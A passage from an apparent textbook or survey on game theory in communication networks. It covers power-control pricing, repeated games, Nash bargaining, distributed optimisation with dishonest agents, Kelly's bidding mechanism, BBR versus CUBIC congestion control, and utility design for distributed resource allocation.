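| Outcome | Powers | Packets that arrive | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2.99, 1.97 | 80%, 80% | 0.269, 0.407 |
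| Charge on power | 2.17, 1.57 | 59%, 71% | 0.272, 0.452 |
| Repeated play at the welfare optimum | 2.20, 1.55 | 61%, 69% | 0.278, 0.446 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 2.26, 1.52 | 65%, 66% | 0.288, 0.434 |

### A charge on power

The first remedy subtracts αx_i from each transmitter's utility. With α = 0.12 in the units used here, the equilibrium powers fall to 2.17 and 1.57. The ratios are then

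γ_1 = 3 × 2.17/(1 + 0.5 × 1.57) = 3.65 and γ_2 = 4 × 1.57/(1 + 0.25 × 2.17) = 4.07.

At these ratios, f is 0.590 and 0.709, and dividing by the powers gives utilities of 0.272 and 0.452. Their sum is almost the maximum, but transmitter 2's utility is 11 per cent higher than at the original equilibrium, while transmitter 1's is only about 1 per cent higher.

These utilities leave out the charge itself, which is 0.260 for transmitter 1 and 0.188 for transmitter 2. If somebody collects it, transmitter 1 keeps only 0.011, compared with 0.269 before. Even if the operator returned the revenue equally to both, transmitter 1 would still end up with only about 0.236. The charge helps both transmitters if it is just a term in their software that nobody has to pay. But then an owner could gain by deleting the term from one device. Transmitter 1, for example, could get 0.299 instead of 0.272.

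Each transmitter needs only the charge and its own ratio and power. In *Efficient Power Control via Pricing in Wireless Data Networks*, Saraydar, Mandayam and Goodman (2002) had the base station broadcast the price to all terminals, and found the method especially helpful in a heavily loaded system. Whoever sets the charge needs much more information, because the right value depends on the gains.

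A small mistake in the charge can leave the game with no equilibrium unless the transmitters randomise. Suppose they really pay the charge and α is 0.13. At the powers where the two first-order conditions meet, transmitter 1's utility after the charge is negative, so it does better by switching off. Transmitter 2 then faces no interference and reduces its power to about 1.07, which makes it worthwhile for transmitter 1 to switch on again. The existence theorem does not apply because transmitter 1's utility after the charge is not quasi-concave. As its power rises from zero, this utility first falls below zero, then climbs to a peak and falls again.

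The charge can also be proportional to the signal-to-interference ratio instead of power. Rasti, Sharafat and Seyfe (2009), in *Pareto-Efficient and Goal-Driven Power Control in Wireless Networks*, prove that the equilibrium under this charge is unique and Pareto optimal if someone chooses the prices well.

### Repeated play with punishment

If the transmitters meet again and again, the threat described earlier for the shared link, a permanent return to the one-round equilibrium after any breach, can hold them at the welfare optimum. Let δ be the weight that a transmitter gives to the next round relative to the current one. Cooperation is worthwhile if

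δ ≥ (utility from a breach - utility from cooperation)/(utility from a breach - utility at the equilibrium).

This is about 0.7 for transmitter 1 and 0.25 for transmitter 2. Transmitter 1 needs more patience because it gains less from the agreement and more from breaking it. If δ is 0.5, perhaps because each round has an even chance of being the last, the agreement fails even though transmitter 2 would keep it.

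The transmitters also need to know which powers to agree on, and calculating the welfare optimum requires all four gains. *A Repeated Game Formulation of Energy-Efficient Decentralized Power Control* (Le Treust and Lasaulce, 2010) reduces this requirement when all the transmitters send to one receiver, by choosing powers at which every signal arrives equally strong. Each transmitter then needs only its own gain and the total power at the receiver, which it can work out from its own power, gain and ratio. The paper proves that every transmitter does at least as well at these powers as at the one-round equilibrium.

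If one transmitter breaks the agreement, the others detect a change in the total. Le Treust and Lasaulce acknowledge that several transmitters could escape detection by coordinating their changes. Small breaches may also be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the channel. In the two-transmitter example, transmitter 2's most profitable breach lowers γ_1 by only about 5 per cent, so a mistaken reading could end cooperation permanently.

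To keep cooperation from breaking down when the transmitters know which round is last, Le Treust and Lasaulce have them cooperate at first, then play the one-round equilibrium in a final phase. If anyone breaks the plan, the others switch to maximum power. The plan is an equilibrium if the game lasts long enough, but it relies on a threat that the punishers would regret carrying out, like the dry-cleaning firm's threat of a low price.

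In their example with 35 transmitters, the final phase takes 2,852 rounds, or about two seconds at 1,500 power updates per second. If the game lasts 15,000 rounds, welfare is about six times its level at the one-round equilibrium. This gain is much larger than the 7 per cent available to the two transmitters, because equilibrium powers rise steeply as more transmitters share the channel.

### Bargaining

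The third remedy is an explicit agreement on the Nash bargaining solution. With the equilibrium as the fallback, this maximises

(u_1 - 0.269)(u_2 - 0.407).

The bargaining solution is to send at 2.26 and 1.52, which gives utilities of 0.288 and 0.434. Each transmitter gains about 7 per cent. At the welfare optimum, transmitter 2 gains almost 10 per cent and transmitter 1 less than 4 per cent. Transmitter 1 therefore does better under the bargaining solution, and transmitter 2 does better at the welfare optimum. Total utility differs by only about 0.2 per cent between the two, so the choice in this example mainly affects how the gain is divided.

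The transmitters have to exchange information to find this solution. Bacci and colleagues note in their signal-processing tutorial that finding it typically requires more knowledge of the channels than finding the equilibrium does. In Panaousis, Politis and Polyzos (2009), a central coordinator calculates the bargaining solution for a group of Wi-Fi access points and announces it to them. A transmitter may have reason to misstate its gains if it expects its report to affect the result.

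The agreement also needs enforcing, because transmitter 1 could still get 0.303 by raising its power alone, and transmitter 2 could get 0.454. If the game is repeated, the same threat of returning to the equilibrium holds both transmitters to the bargaining solution when δ is at least about 0.43, compared with 0.7 for the welfare optimum. The more even division leaves neither transmitter with much more reason to cheat than the other. With more than two transmitters, some may do better by making a separate deal, a possibility not included in the product of gains.

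### Energy-efficient power control in 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses bits per joule, but not always in a game. Tsampazi (2026), in *Cross-Layer Optimization and System-Level Design of Next-Generation Wireless Networks*, keeps the game and adds a leader that moves first. Each device then chooses its uplink power to maximise its own energy efficiency.

Other models let one controller set all the transmit powers, and it has to decide how to combine the devices' efficiencies. *Fluid Antenna System Meets Low-Resolution ADCs in Energy-Efficient Cell-Free Massive MIMO* (2026) maximises the total rate divided by the total power and guarantees each user a minimum rate. Without that minimum, a controller maximising the same ratio in the two-transmitter example would switch transmitter 1 off. Transmitter 2 alone would deliver 0.711 bits per joule in the units used here. No profile in which both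 send can match this, because the network's ratio is then an average of the two transmitters' ratios, which are both lower. A controller that maximised the sum of the two utilities would keep both on, since 0.278 + 0.446 = 0.724, which is slightly more than 0.711.

*Weighted-Sum Energy Efficiency Maximization in User-Centric Uplink Cell-Free Massive MIMO* (Kim, Van der Perre and Choi, 2025) uses a weighted sum of this kind, partly because the network-wide ratio allows one device's gain to make up for another's loss. In simulations with varied requirements, its method achieved a weighted sum more than 20 per cent higher than that of a method built around the network-wide ratio. This should be expected, since the method maximises the weighted sum, but the paper also reports lower power consumption and higher data rates.

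Kim and colleagues also count the power that a device's circuits use, which the 2015 example leaves out. In a game, this would change the best response. Suppose transmitter 1's circuits use a constant power of 3, about as much as it transmits at the equilibrium. If transmitter 2's power stays the same, transmitter 1's target rises from 4.5 to about 5.3, because getting more packets through in the same time spreads the circuits' energy use over more packets. The target then also depends on the interference, so a transmitter can no longer aim for a fixed ratio.

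Some recent power games use other utilities. *Distributed Power Control for Equal-Priority NGSO Mega-Constellation Coexistence* (2026) models two satellite operators that each divide a power budget among their links to maximise a weighted sum of data rates. When the operators barely interfere with each other, the game is close to a potential game, because a change in either operator's powers changes a single shared function by almost as much as it changes that operator's utility. *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Nash Equilibria with Black-Box Utilities* (2025) searches for equilibria among 20 links whose utilities weigh data rate against power, without knowing the formulas for those utilities. When interference is strong, every link transmits at maximum power at equilibrium, as in the example with a processing gain of 2.

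A model that its authors call a game may be a team problem. *Cooperative MARL-Based Energy-Efficient Power Control for Two-Hop Relaying Networks* (Qu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "cooperative game" between relays that forward a signal. Each relay sets its own power, but all of them have the same utility, the energy efficiency of the whole system. The paper uses Nash's theorem to argue that an optimal joint choice exists. The theorem guarantees only an equilibrium, which in a team may be worse than the best joint choice. With finitely many power levels, however, a best joint choice exists anyway.

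Each relay has only measurements of its own channels from one time slot earlier, and learns by trial and error which power to use. In a simulation with five relays, performance was about 5.2 per cent below the optimum computed from current measurements of every channel. The correlation between successive channel states was only 0.1, so the old measurements contained little information, and a good fixed setting might have done nearly as well. A single learner that set all five powers had the old measurements of every channel but did slightly worse than the separate relays, achieving 0.680 bits per joule per hertz against their 0.685. With four power levels per relay, it had to choose among 1,024 combinations, while each separate relay compared only four options.

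## What changes when agents follow a common rule

The relays in the last example learned by trial and error how much power to use. In distributed optimisation, a designer writes the procedure in advance, and the proof that it finds the best solution assumes that every agent follows it. Either procedure below can become a game if an agent stops following it.

### Averaging with neighbours

The standard problem is to choose x to minimise the total cost

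f_1(x) + f_2(x) + ... + f_n(x),

when agent i knows only its own cost function f_i. Here x may be one decision that applies to everyone, such as a common power level, or a list of how much of a resource each agent gets. Nedić and Ozdaglar (2009), in *Distributed subgradient methods for multi-agent optimization*, analysed a method that solves this problem without collecting the functions in one place.

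Each agent keeps its own estimate x_i of the best decision. In every round it exchanges estimates with its neighbours, takes a weighted average of theirs and its own, and adds a small step that lowers its own cost:

new x_i = a_i1x_1 + ... + a_inx_n - αd_i.

The weight a_ij is zero if agent j is not a neighbour, d_i is the derivative of f_i at agent i's current estimate, and α is the step size. The averaging spreads information about the agents' cost functions through the network, so no agent has to send its own function.

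Suppose three radio cells in a row must agree on one power level. Their ideal levels are 1, 2 and 6, and each cell's cost is the squared distance from its ideal, so the total cost is lowest at 3. Each cell gives a weight of 1/3 to each neighbour and the rest to itself. If all the estimates start at zero and the step size α is 0.1, the first round takes them to 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2. In the second round, cell 1 averages its own 0.2 with its neighbour's 0.4 to get 0.267. It then adds 0.16, because a higher level would still reduce its cost, and reaches 0.427.

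The estimates never quite agree, because each cell keeps moving its estimate towards its own ideal, and they settle at about 2.15, 2.83 and 4.02. With α = 0.01 they settle much closer together, at 2.87, 2.98 and 3.15, but their mean closes only 2 per cent of its distance from 3 in each round, instead of 20 per cent. Nedić, Olshevsky and colleagues (2008), in *Distributed Subgradient Methods and Quantization Effects*, prove an error bound with the same trade-off. One part of the error shrinks over the rounds, and the rest depends on α and remains. They also show that the bound grows only polynomially with the number of agents, whereas in the earlier analysis it grew exponentially. If agents can send only rounded numbers, rounding adds another lasting error.

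A step size that shrinks slowly towards zero removes the disagreement. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) gives the usual conditions for all the estimates to reach an exact minimiser. The steps must add up to infinity, so that the estimates can move any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum. The network must stay connected, and the weights each agent gives must add up to 1, as must the weights it receives. If some agents receive more weight than others, the procedure can minimise a weighted sum in which those agents' costs count for more.

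### A price for capacity

A different procedure suits a resource with a hard limit. Suppose user i gets a benefit U_i(x_i) from a rate x_i, and the rates may not add up to more than C. Attaching a price λ to the limit turns the objective into

[U_1(x_1) - λx_1] + ... + [U_n(x_n) - λx_n] + λC.

Each bracket contains only one user's rate, so for a given price the problem splits into n separate problems. The link sends the price λ to every user, and each user chooses the rate that maximises its own bracket. The link then raises the price if total demand exceeds C and lowers it if capacity is left over.

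In an earlier example, two users with benefits 2 log x_1 and log x_2 shared a link with a capacity of 1. They respond to a price λ with rates of 2/λ and 1/λ. In each round, the link changes its price by the excess demand.

| Round | Price | User 1 | User 2 | Total demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.800 | 0.400 | 1.200 |
| 3 | 2.70 | 0.741 | 0.370 | 1.111 |
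| 4 | 2.81 | 0.711 | 0.356 | 1.067 |
| Limit | 3.00 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1.000 |

Until the price settles, the users ask for more than the link can carry, so a real system needs a queue or some other way to handle the excess. If the link changed its price by more than six times the excess demand, the price would overshoot and not settle at 3.

*Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) derives two families of algorithms for whole networks from this idea. In one, the network signals congestion, and in the other, it sets explicit rates based on shadow prices. The price need not involve money, because a common rule can prescribe that a device respond to λ as if its owner had to pay.

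### Algorithms that seek an equilibrium

Players can also use a distributed procedure to find an equilibrium. In their signal-processing tutorial, Bacci and colleagues note that the solution of a game is often the point where several automata running iterative algorithms converge. Users of the shared link can find an equilibrium without exchanging messages if they can measure quality. If they cannot, each can keep an estimate of the total traffic, average it with its neighbours' estimates, and use the result to calculate its next rate.

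| | Averaging | Price on capacity | Equilibrium seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an agent knows | Its own cost and its neighbours' estimates | Its own benefit and the price | Its own utility and an estimate of the others' strategies |
| What it sends | Its estimate of the common decision | Its chosen rate | Its estimate of the others' strategies, or its own strategy |
| What it improves | Its own cost, while averaging with its neighbours | Its own benefit minus the price | Its own utility |
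| Where the procedure ends | Lowest total cost | Highest total benefit within capacity | An equilibrium |

The messages can look much the same in all three columns. An agent in the averaging procedure gives up part of its own advantage every time it moves towards its neighbours' estimates, whereas a player in equilibrium seeking does not have to give anything up at the end, because its final strategy is a best response.

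That protection covers only the final strategies. Suppose user 1 relies on user 2's messages, and user 2 announces that it will send at the full rate of 1. User 1 then sends nothing, and user 2 can send 1/2 and get 1/4 instead of the 1/9 it would get at the equilibrium. So even in an algorithm for playing a game, the common rule has to include honest messages. The lie stops working if user 1 can measure quality for itself, because it will notice that the link is half empty.

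### Bidding for a share of the link

A pricing procedure becomes a game when users realise that they can influence the price. Frank Kelly proposed a market of this kind for communication networks in 1997. On a link of capacity 1, user i offers a payment w_i, and the manager divides the capacity in proportion to the payments. The price per unit is then the sum of the bids, and the user's share is

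x_i = w_i/(w_1 + ... + w_n).

The manager wants to maximise welfare, defined as the total benefit U_1(x_1) + ... + U_n(x_n). Payments do not affect welfare because the manager receives whatever the users pay.

A price taker treats the price as fixed and bids until the benefit of a little more capacity, U_i'(x_i), equals the price. This marginal benefit is therefore the same for every user with a positive share. Welfare is then at its maximum, since moving capacity from one user to another would not increase it. Johari and Tsitsiklis set out Kelly's proof that such a price exists and leads to an allocation that maximises welfare, provided that the benefits are smooth, increasing and concave.

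A user who anticipates its own effect on the price bids less. If the others bid b in total, user i maximises

U_i(w_i/(w_i + b)) - w_i.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

U_i'(x_i)(1 - x_i) = price.

The factor 1 - x_i appears because a higher bid also raises the price of the capacity that the user would have got anyway. The factor makes little difference to a user with 1 per cent of the link but halves the marginal benefit of a user with 50 per cent. Users with large shares therefore reduce their bids the most.

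Suppose user 1 gets a benefit of 1 per unit of capacity and user 2 gets 1/2. If both take the price as given, the price is 1, user 1 gets the whole link, and welfare is 1. If both anticipate the price, the condition becomes

1 - x_1 = (1/2)(1 - x_2) = x_1/2,

so x_1 = 2/3 and x_2 = 1/3. The price is 1/3, and the bids are 2/9 and 1/9. Welfare is 2/3 + 1/6 = 5/6 of the maximum. After paying, user 1 keeps 4/9 and user 2 keeps 1/18, whereas neither kept anything when they took the price as given. The manager's revenue falls from 1 to 1/3. Both users therefore have a reason to anticipate, even though total welfare falls.

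### Why at least three quarters remains

The 3/4 bound that Johari and Tsitsiklis proved applies to this game for any number of users. They begin by showing that straight-line benefits are the worst case. They take any equilibrium and replace each benefit curve with its tangent at the user's equilibrium share. The equilibrium stays the same because its conditions use only the curves' slopes at those shares. Its welfare also stays the same, while the best attainable welfare cannot fall, because a concave curve lies on or below its tangent. They then lower each tangent until it passes through the origin. This subtracts the same amount from both welfare figures, so the ratio of equilibrium welfare to the best attainable welfare falls or stays the same.

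The remaining step is to find the worst set of slopes. Let user 1 have the highest slope and scale it to 1, so that the best allocation gives user 1 everything and produces a welfare of 1. Let y be user 1's share at the equilibrium. The price is then 1 - y, and any other user with a share x_i must have a slope of (1 - y)/(1 - x_i). Welfare is therefore

y + (1 - y)[x_2/(1 - x_2) + ... + x_n/(1 - x_n)].

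The others' shares add up to 1 - y. Because x/(1 - x) rises ever more steeply, the sum in brackets is smallest when they all have equal shares. It falls further as the number of users grows, since each share becomes tiny and x/(1 - x) approaches x. In the limit the sum is 1 - y, which leaves

y + (1 - y)^2 = 1 - y + y^2.

This is lowest at y = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. In the worst case, one user with a slope of 1 gets half the link, and many small users with slopes of about 1/2 share the rest. With only two users, welfare cannot fall below about 0.83, so slopes of 1 and 1/2 are close to the worst pair.

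The guarantee requires that benefits not be negative at a zero share, which excludes logarithmic benefit functions. Benefits need not be linear, so in that respect the guarantee is stronger than the 4/3 bound for traffic, which fails when delays are not linear.

In a network, the bidding game may have no equilibrium. Suppose every user needs two links in a row, and the second has twice the capacity of the first. If users bid on the second link, at least one of them gets more capacity there than it can use and would gain by bidding less. If nobody bids on it, nobody gets any capacity there, and any user would gain by making a tiny bid. Johari and Tsitsiklis solve this by letting users request free capacity on a link where nobody else pays, and the 3/4 bound then holds for the whole network. They later present another mechanism in *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded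 Efficiency Loss* (2006), which is fully efficient when users take prices as given and limits the efficiency loss when they anticipate their effect on prices.

### One defector on the shared link

When users anticipate the price in Kelly's scheme, total welfare falls by at most a quarter. When one user on the shared link stops following the common rule, total welfare does not fall permanently, but the user who still follows the rule ends up with nothing.

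Suppose both users start at 1/4 and are supposed to climb the gradient of total welfare, 1 - 2S. User 2 does so, but user 1 always switches to its best response, (1 - x_2)/2. Total traffic is then (1 + x_2)/2, and the gradient that user 2 follows becomes

1 - (1 + x_2) = -x_2.

The gradient is negative whenever user 2 sends anything, so user 2 keeps reducing its rate. If each step is a tenth of the gradient, the rate falls by 10 per cent each time.

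| Steps by user 2 | User 1 sends | User 2 sends | User 1 gets | User 2 gets | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.234 |
| 5 | 0.426 | 0.148 | 0.182 | 0.063 | 0.245 |
| 10 | 0.456 | 0.087 | 0.208 | 0.040 | 0.248 |
| 20 | 0.485 | 0.030 | 0.235 | 0.015 | 0.250 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 |

User 1 ends up with the whole benefit of the link. Welfare rises at every step and reaches its maximum, so an engineer who monitored only welfare would conclude that the system was working perfectly. User 2's device works as designed, reducing its own traffic whenever the link is overloaded, no matter who caused the overload.

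A device that stayed at 1/4 would be much harder to exploit, because User 1 could then get only 0.141. The common rule is vulnerable because it adapts, and it has to adapt if the number of users or the capacity can change.

The choice between following the rule and best-responding is itself a game. Each cell below gives user 1's utility, then user 2's, once the rates have settled.

| | User 2 follows the rule | User 2 best-responds |
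|---|---|---|
| User 1 follows the rule | 0.125, 0.125 | 0, 0.250 |
| User 1 best-responds | 0.250, 0 | 0.111, 0.111 |

Best-responding is better for each user whatever the other does, and if both do it they return to the equilibrium of 1/3 each. The incentive to defect from the rule by best-responding grows with the number of users. Ten users who follow the rule from equal starting rates get 0.025 each, but if one defects, that user gets 0.25. If k users defect, the rest still end up sending nothing, and each defector gets 1/(k+1)^2 once the defectors' rates have settled. Even with five defectors, each gets about 0.028, which is more than the 0.025 they would get if everyone complied.

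### False estimates and false functions

An agent can manipulate the averaging procedure in a similar way. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that when the step size shrinks to zero, all the agents converge to the estimate of one agent that never changes it, provided that agent's messages can reach everyone through the network. Averaging keeps pulling the others towards the fixed value, while the steps they take to reduce their own costs shrink to zero.

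In the three-cell example, suppose cell 3 holds its estimate at its ideal of 6. With a constant step size of α = 0.1, the other two cells settle at about 2.77 and 3.84. With α = 0.01, they settle at 5.28 and 5.53, and with shrinking steps, both converge to 6. Smaller steps give a more accurate result when everyone complies, but they also give a stubborn agent more influence over the others. Cell 3's cost at the agreed level falls from 9 to 0, so it could behave this way out of self-interest rather than malice.

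Other agents might notice a value that never moves, so cell 3 can instead follow the procedure exactly but with a false cost function. If it pretends that its ideal is 15, the procedure gives (1 + 2 + 15)/3 = 6. Sundaram and Gharesifard show that this works against any algorithm that always finds the optimum when everyone is honest. An honest agent could have had the false function, so the messages contain no evidence of the lie. Groves found the same problem with managers who report to headquarters.

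The theorem assumes that almost any convex function is plausible. If everyone knows that no cell could need a level above 10, cell 3 can claim an ideal level of at most 10, and the result is 4.33. A designer can therefore limit the damage by restricting what agents may report, if reliable limits exist.

Sundaram and Gharesifard's remedy is to have each agent ignore extreme values. An agent that may have up to F dishonest neighbours discards the F highest estimates above its own and the F lowest below its own. If there are fewer than F on either side, it discards all of them on that side. It averages the rest as before. If the network is sufficiently well connected and the steps shrink, the honest agents end up within the range of their own ideal values, whatever the dishonest ones do. The three cells in a row have too few connections for this. Cell 1 receives estimates only from cell 2 and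 would often discard them.

Even when no cell lies, filtering can make the cells miss the true optimum, because an honest cell with an unusually high ideal looks the same as a liar and its neighbours may ignore it. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) describes this loss of optimality as the price of resilience. The survey also notes that under some attacks the honest agents may never settle on a constant value, even though they stay within the safe range.

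### CUBIC and BBR on the Internet

Internet congestion control is a large working example of rules that agents can abandon. A sending computer adjusts its rate according to signs of congestion, and website operators can choose the algorithm their servers use. CUBIC, long the dominant choice, cuts the amount of data it has in transit by 30 per cent when a packet is lost. BBR, which Google introduced in 2016, limits the data it has in transit based on estimates of the available bandwidth and the shortest round-trip time, and mostly ignores losses.

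In *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) model websites' choice between CUBIC and BBR as a game in which utility is throughput. They report that Dropbox, YouTube and Spotify cited better throughput as a reason for switching to BBR. According to their conference slides, 18 per cent of the 20,000 most popular websites had adopted BBR within three years, and they estimate that it accounts for more than 40 per cent of Internet traffic.

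BBR's advantage comes partly from a measurement error. Every ten seconds or so, a BBR flow (one stream of data) almost stops sending so that the queue can empty and it can measure the shortest round-trip time. CUBIC flows do not stop, so some of their packets stay in the queue and the measured time is too long. The BBR flow then keeps more data in transit than it should. Mishra and colleagues use this effect to predict how much of a link's capacity the BBR flows will get as a group.

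Suppose ten flows, some using CUBIC and the rest BBR, share a link whose buffer holds three times as much data as the path itself. If all the CUBIC flows back off together, which is close to what Mishra and colleagues observed, then by their equations the BBR flows get half of the link's capacity in total, however many BBR flows there are.

| BBR flows | Each BBR flow gets | Each CUBIC flow gets |
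|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.6% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 5.6% | 50.0% |

The first flow to switch to BBR gains a lot, but each further switch divides the same half of the link among more flows. With four BBR flows, a CUBIC flow can still raise its share from 8.3 to 10 per cent by switching. With five of each, any flow that switched would drop from 10 to 8.3 per cent, so this mix is an equilibrium. Mishra and colleagues predict on similar grounds that BBR will not completely replace CUBIC while throughput is the main consideration. The equilibrium mix depends on the size of the buffer. With a buffer 1.5 times the data the path can hold, the same equations give BBR about 75 per cent of the link, and the equilibrium has eight BBR flows and two CUBIC flows.

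Later measurements cast doubt on that prediction. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, tested every mix of BBR and CUBIC among ten flows on an emulated link with this smaller buffer. The BBR flows consistently took more than a proportional share, especially when they were in a minority. If BBR has this advantage in every mix, even a lone CUBIC flow gets less than a tenth of the link and would gain by switching, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to use BBR. Srivastava, Fund and Panwar (2023), in *Some of the Internet may be Heading Towards BBR Dominance*, also suggest, based on experiments, that BBR could become dominant in part of the Internet.

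According to Scherrer and colleagues, the earlier model was less accurate in their tests because it assumes that the rates settle, whereas they often oscillate. When CUBIC has many packets in the queue, BBR overestimates the round-trip time and sends more, so CUBIC slows down. At the next measurement the queue is short, so BBR estimates the time correctly and sends less, and CUBIC recovers. They found the greatest unfairness in the mixes that oscillated, which had one to five BBR flows. Their dynamic model, which tracks rates over time, predicted the shares better. According to *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (2025), an earlier version of this model also agreed with experiments on five BBR flows and five others across a wide range of buffer sizes.

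Both studies used long transfers. In a mailing-list discussion that Taht (2022) started about the game model, Neal Cardwell, one of BBR's developers, stressed that the model covers only the steady state of bulk flows and leaves out short flows such as web pages. A short flow may finish before its rate has settled. Website operators may also care about delay, or may simply keep the default algorithm. The measurements therefore show what an operator could gain by switching algorithms on a particular kind of link, but they are weaker evidence about what will happen across the whole Internet.

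The adoption of BBR shows that operators will change a shared rule when they expect to benefit. Not all of them switched for purely selfish reasons, since BBR was also designed to reduce delay. But a model assuming that everyone would keep using CUBIC would have been wrong within a few years.

### Making compliance worthwhile

One way to protect a common rule is to reduce what a defector can gain. Nagle's scheme gives each source its own queue at the switch, so a source that sends too much mainly delays its own packets. However, the switch has to keep track of every source, and a user may still gain by posing as several sources.

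Another way is to charge users for the harm they cause. On the shared link, user 1's traffic costs user 2 an amount x_1x_2. If user 1 has to pay this amount, its utility becomes

x_1(1 - S) - x_1x_2,

and the derivative with respect to x_1 is 1 - 2S. This is exactly the gradient in the common rule, so a user who follows the rule is now climbing its own utility. At 1/4 each, though, both users pay 1/16 and keep only 1/16, which is less than the 1/9 they would get at the equilibrium without the charge.

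Returning the money makes up for this only if the refund does not depend on what a user sends. The two charges total 2x_1x_2, so dividing the revenue equally would return x_1x_2 to each user and cancel the charge. A fixed refund of 1/16 would leave each user with 1/8 and keep the incentive, but someone has to calculate it in advance and cover any shortfall if the users send less than expected.

Charges alone are not enough if the users also run the procedure that calculates them, because they can misreport their preferences, alter messages they pass on, or do their part of the calculation incorrectly. Parkes and Shneidman (2004), in *Distributed Implementations of Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, call an implementation faithful if no participant can gain by departing from any part of the procedure as long as the others follow it, whatever the participants' preferences are.

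The mechanisms in the title choose the allocation with the highest total reported benefit and charge each participant the benefit that the others lose because it takes part. In the earlier example with benefits of 1 and 1/2 per unit, user 1 gets the whole link and pays 1/2, the benefit user 2 would otherwise have had. Welfare is 1 instead of 5/6. User 1 cannot lower its payment by changing its report unless it gives up the link. User 2 could win the link by reporting a benefit above 1, but it would then pay 1 for a link worth 1/2 to it.

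If user 1 calculated its own bill, it could enter zero. Parkes and Shneidman therefore assign such calculations to participants whose own outcomes do not depend on the answer. User 2 has no reason to falsify user 1's bill, because the money goes to someone else, but it has no reason to calculate the bill carefully either. Parkes and Shneidman also propose giving the same calculation to several participants and penalising them if the answers differ, which gives user 2 a reason to take care.

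These safeguards require extra computing and messages, as well as a trusted party that can collect payments and fines. They also protect only against participants who act alone. User 1 could offer user 2 a bribe of 1/4 to report a benefit of zero. User 1's bill would then fall from 1/2 to zero, and each user would be better off by 1/4 at the expense of whoever collects the payments.

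## When a designer writes the utilities

A designer needs charges, refunds and fines only if the participants have interests of their own. If the designer programs every machine, nobody has to pay, because the charge can go into the formula that each machine maximises. On the shared link with two users, for example, the designer can give user 1's device the utility x_1(1 - S) - x_1x_2, where x_1x_2 is the charge for harm to user 2.

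A designer who writes the utilities can use a game to build a distributed algorithm. The designer gives each machine a utility and a learning rule, such as best-responding in turn, that leads to an equilibrium. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, contrast this with road traffic, where drivers already have their own costs and an operator can only add tolls or rebates. The machines' utilities are good if the game's equilibria have high welfare by the designer's measure.

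### Rewards that depend on how many agents share a resource

Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, study agents that each choose a set of resources. For example, a camera might choose which areas to watch. The agents are the players, and an agent's strategy set lists the sets of resources it may choose. Welfare adds up over the resources:

W = sum of v_r w(j_r) over all chosen resources r.

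Here v_r is the value of resource r, j_r is the number of agents that choose it, and w(j) describes how the benefit depends on that number. In a coverage problem, one agent is enough to obtain a resource's full value, so w(j) = 1 for every j ≥ 1.

An agent's utility adds up over the resources it chooses:

u_i = sum of v_r f(j_r) over agent i's resources.

The designer chooses only the list f(1), f(2), ..., f(n), where f(j) determines what each agent receives when j agents use the same resource. Choosing this list requires knowing w and the largest possible number of agents, but not the resource values or the strategy sets. Once the system is running, each agent needs to know only the values of the resources it could choose and how many other agents are on each. Every such game has a potential function, so an equilibrium exists, and agents that best-respond in turn reach one.

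The obvious utility is the system objective itself, u_i = W for every agent, which makes the agents a team. Marginal contribution instead gives each agent the amount that welfare would lose if it dropped out, so

f(j) = w(j) - w(j - 1).

An agent's marginal contribution equals the system objective W minus a term that depends only on the other agents' choices. Using it as each agent's utility therefore gives the same best responses and equilibria as using W, but an agent can calculate it from local information. On the link, user 1's marginal contribution is S(1 - S) - x_2(1 - x_2), which simplifies to the utility with the charge for harm.

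Equal share divides the welfare at each resource equally among the agents there, so f(j) = w(j)/j. It is the only f for which the agents' utilities always add up to total welfare, a property called budget balance.

The designer does not know which game the agents will face, so a useful measure is the lowest price of anarchy over all the games that could arise. For coverage problems with any number of agents, this guarantee is 1/2 whether the agents' utilities are the system objective, marginal contribution or equal share, but a different f can give a higher guarantee.

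### A coverage example

Suppose agent 1 can take resource a or b, each worth 1, and agent 2 can take a or c, where c is worth 0. The best profile is (b, a), which has welfare 2. The table compares marginal contribution, where f(2) = 0, with a utility where f(2) = 1/2. Each pair lists agent 1's utility first.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Welfare | Utilities if f(2) = 0 | Utilities if f(2) = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
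| a, a | 1 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| a, c | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| b, a | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| b, c | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

Under marginal contribution, (a, c) is an equilibrium with half the maximum welfare. Agent 1 would also get 1 on b, and agent 2 would get nothing by joining agent 1 on a. If each agent's utility is the system objective instead, (a, c) is still an equilibrium, because neither agent can raise welfare alone.

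With f(2) = 1/2, agent 2 leaves c for a, since half of a is worth more to it than all of c. Agent 1's utility then drops to 1/2, so it moves to b and gets 1. The resulting allocation, (b, a), is now the only equilibrium.

The example also works without ties. Suppose b is worth 0.9 and c is worth 0.1. Welfare at (a, c) is then 1.1, and under marginal contribution each agent would strictly lose by moving, although (b, a) would give 1.9. With f(2) = 1/2, agent 2 still moves to a. Welfare falls to 1 for one turn, then rises to 1.9 when agent 1 moves to b.

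A utility that differs from the system's objective can lead to higher welfare because an agent that maximises welfare directly never makes a move that lowers it, even if the move would prompt another agent to make a larger improvement. Rewarding agents for sharing a resource makes them crowd each other, and the crowding causes whichever agent has a good alternative to move to it.

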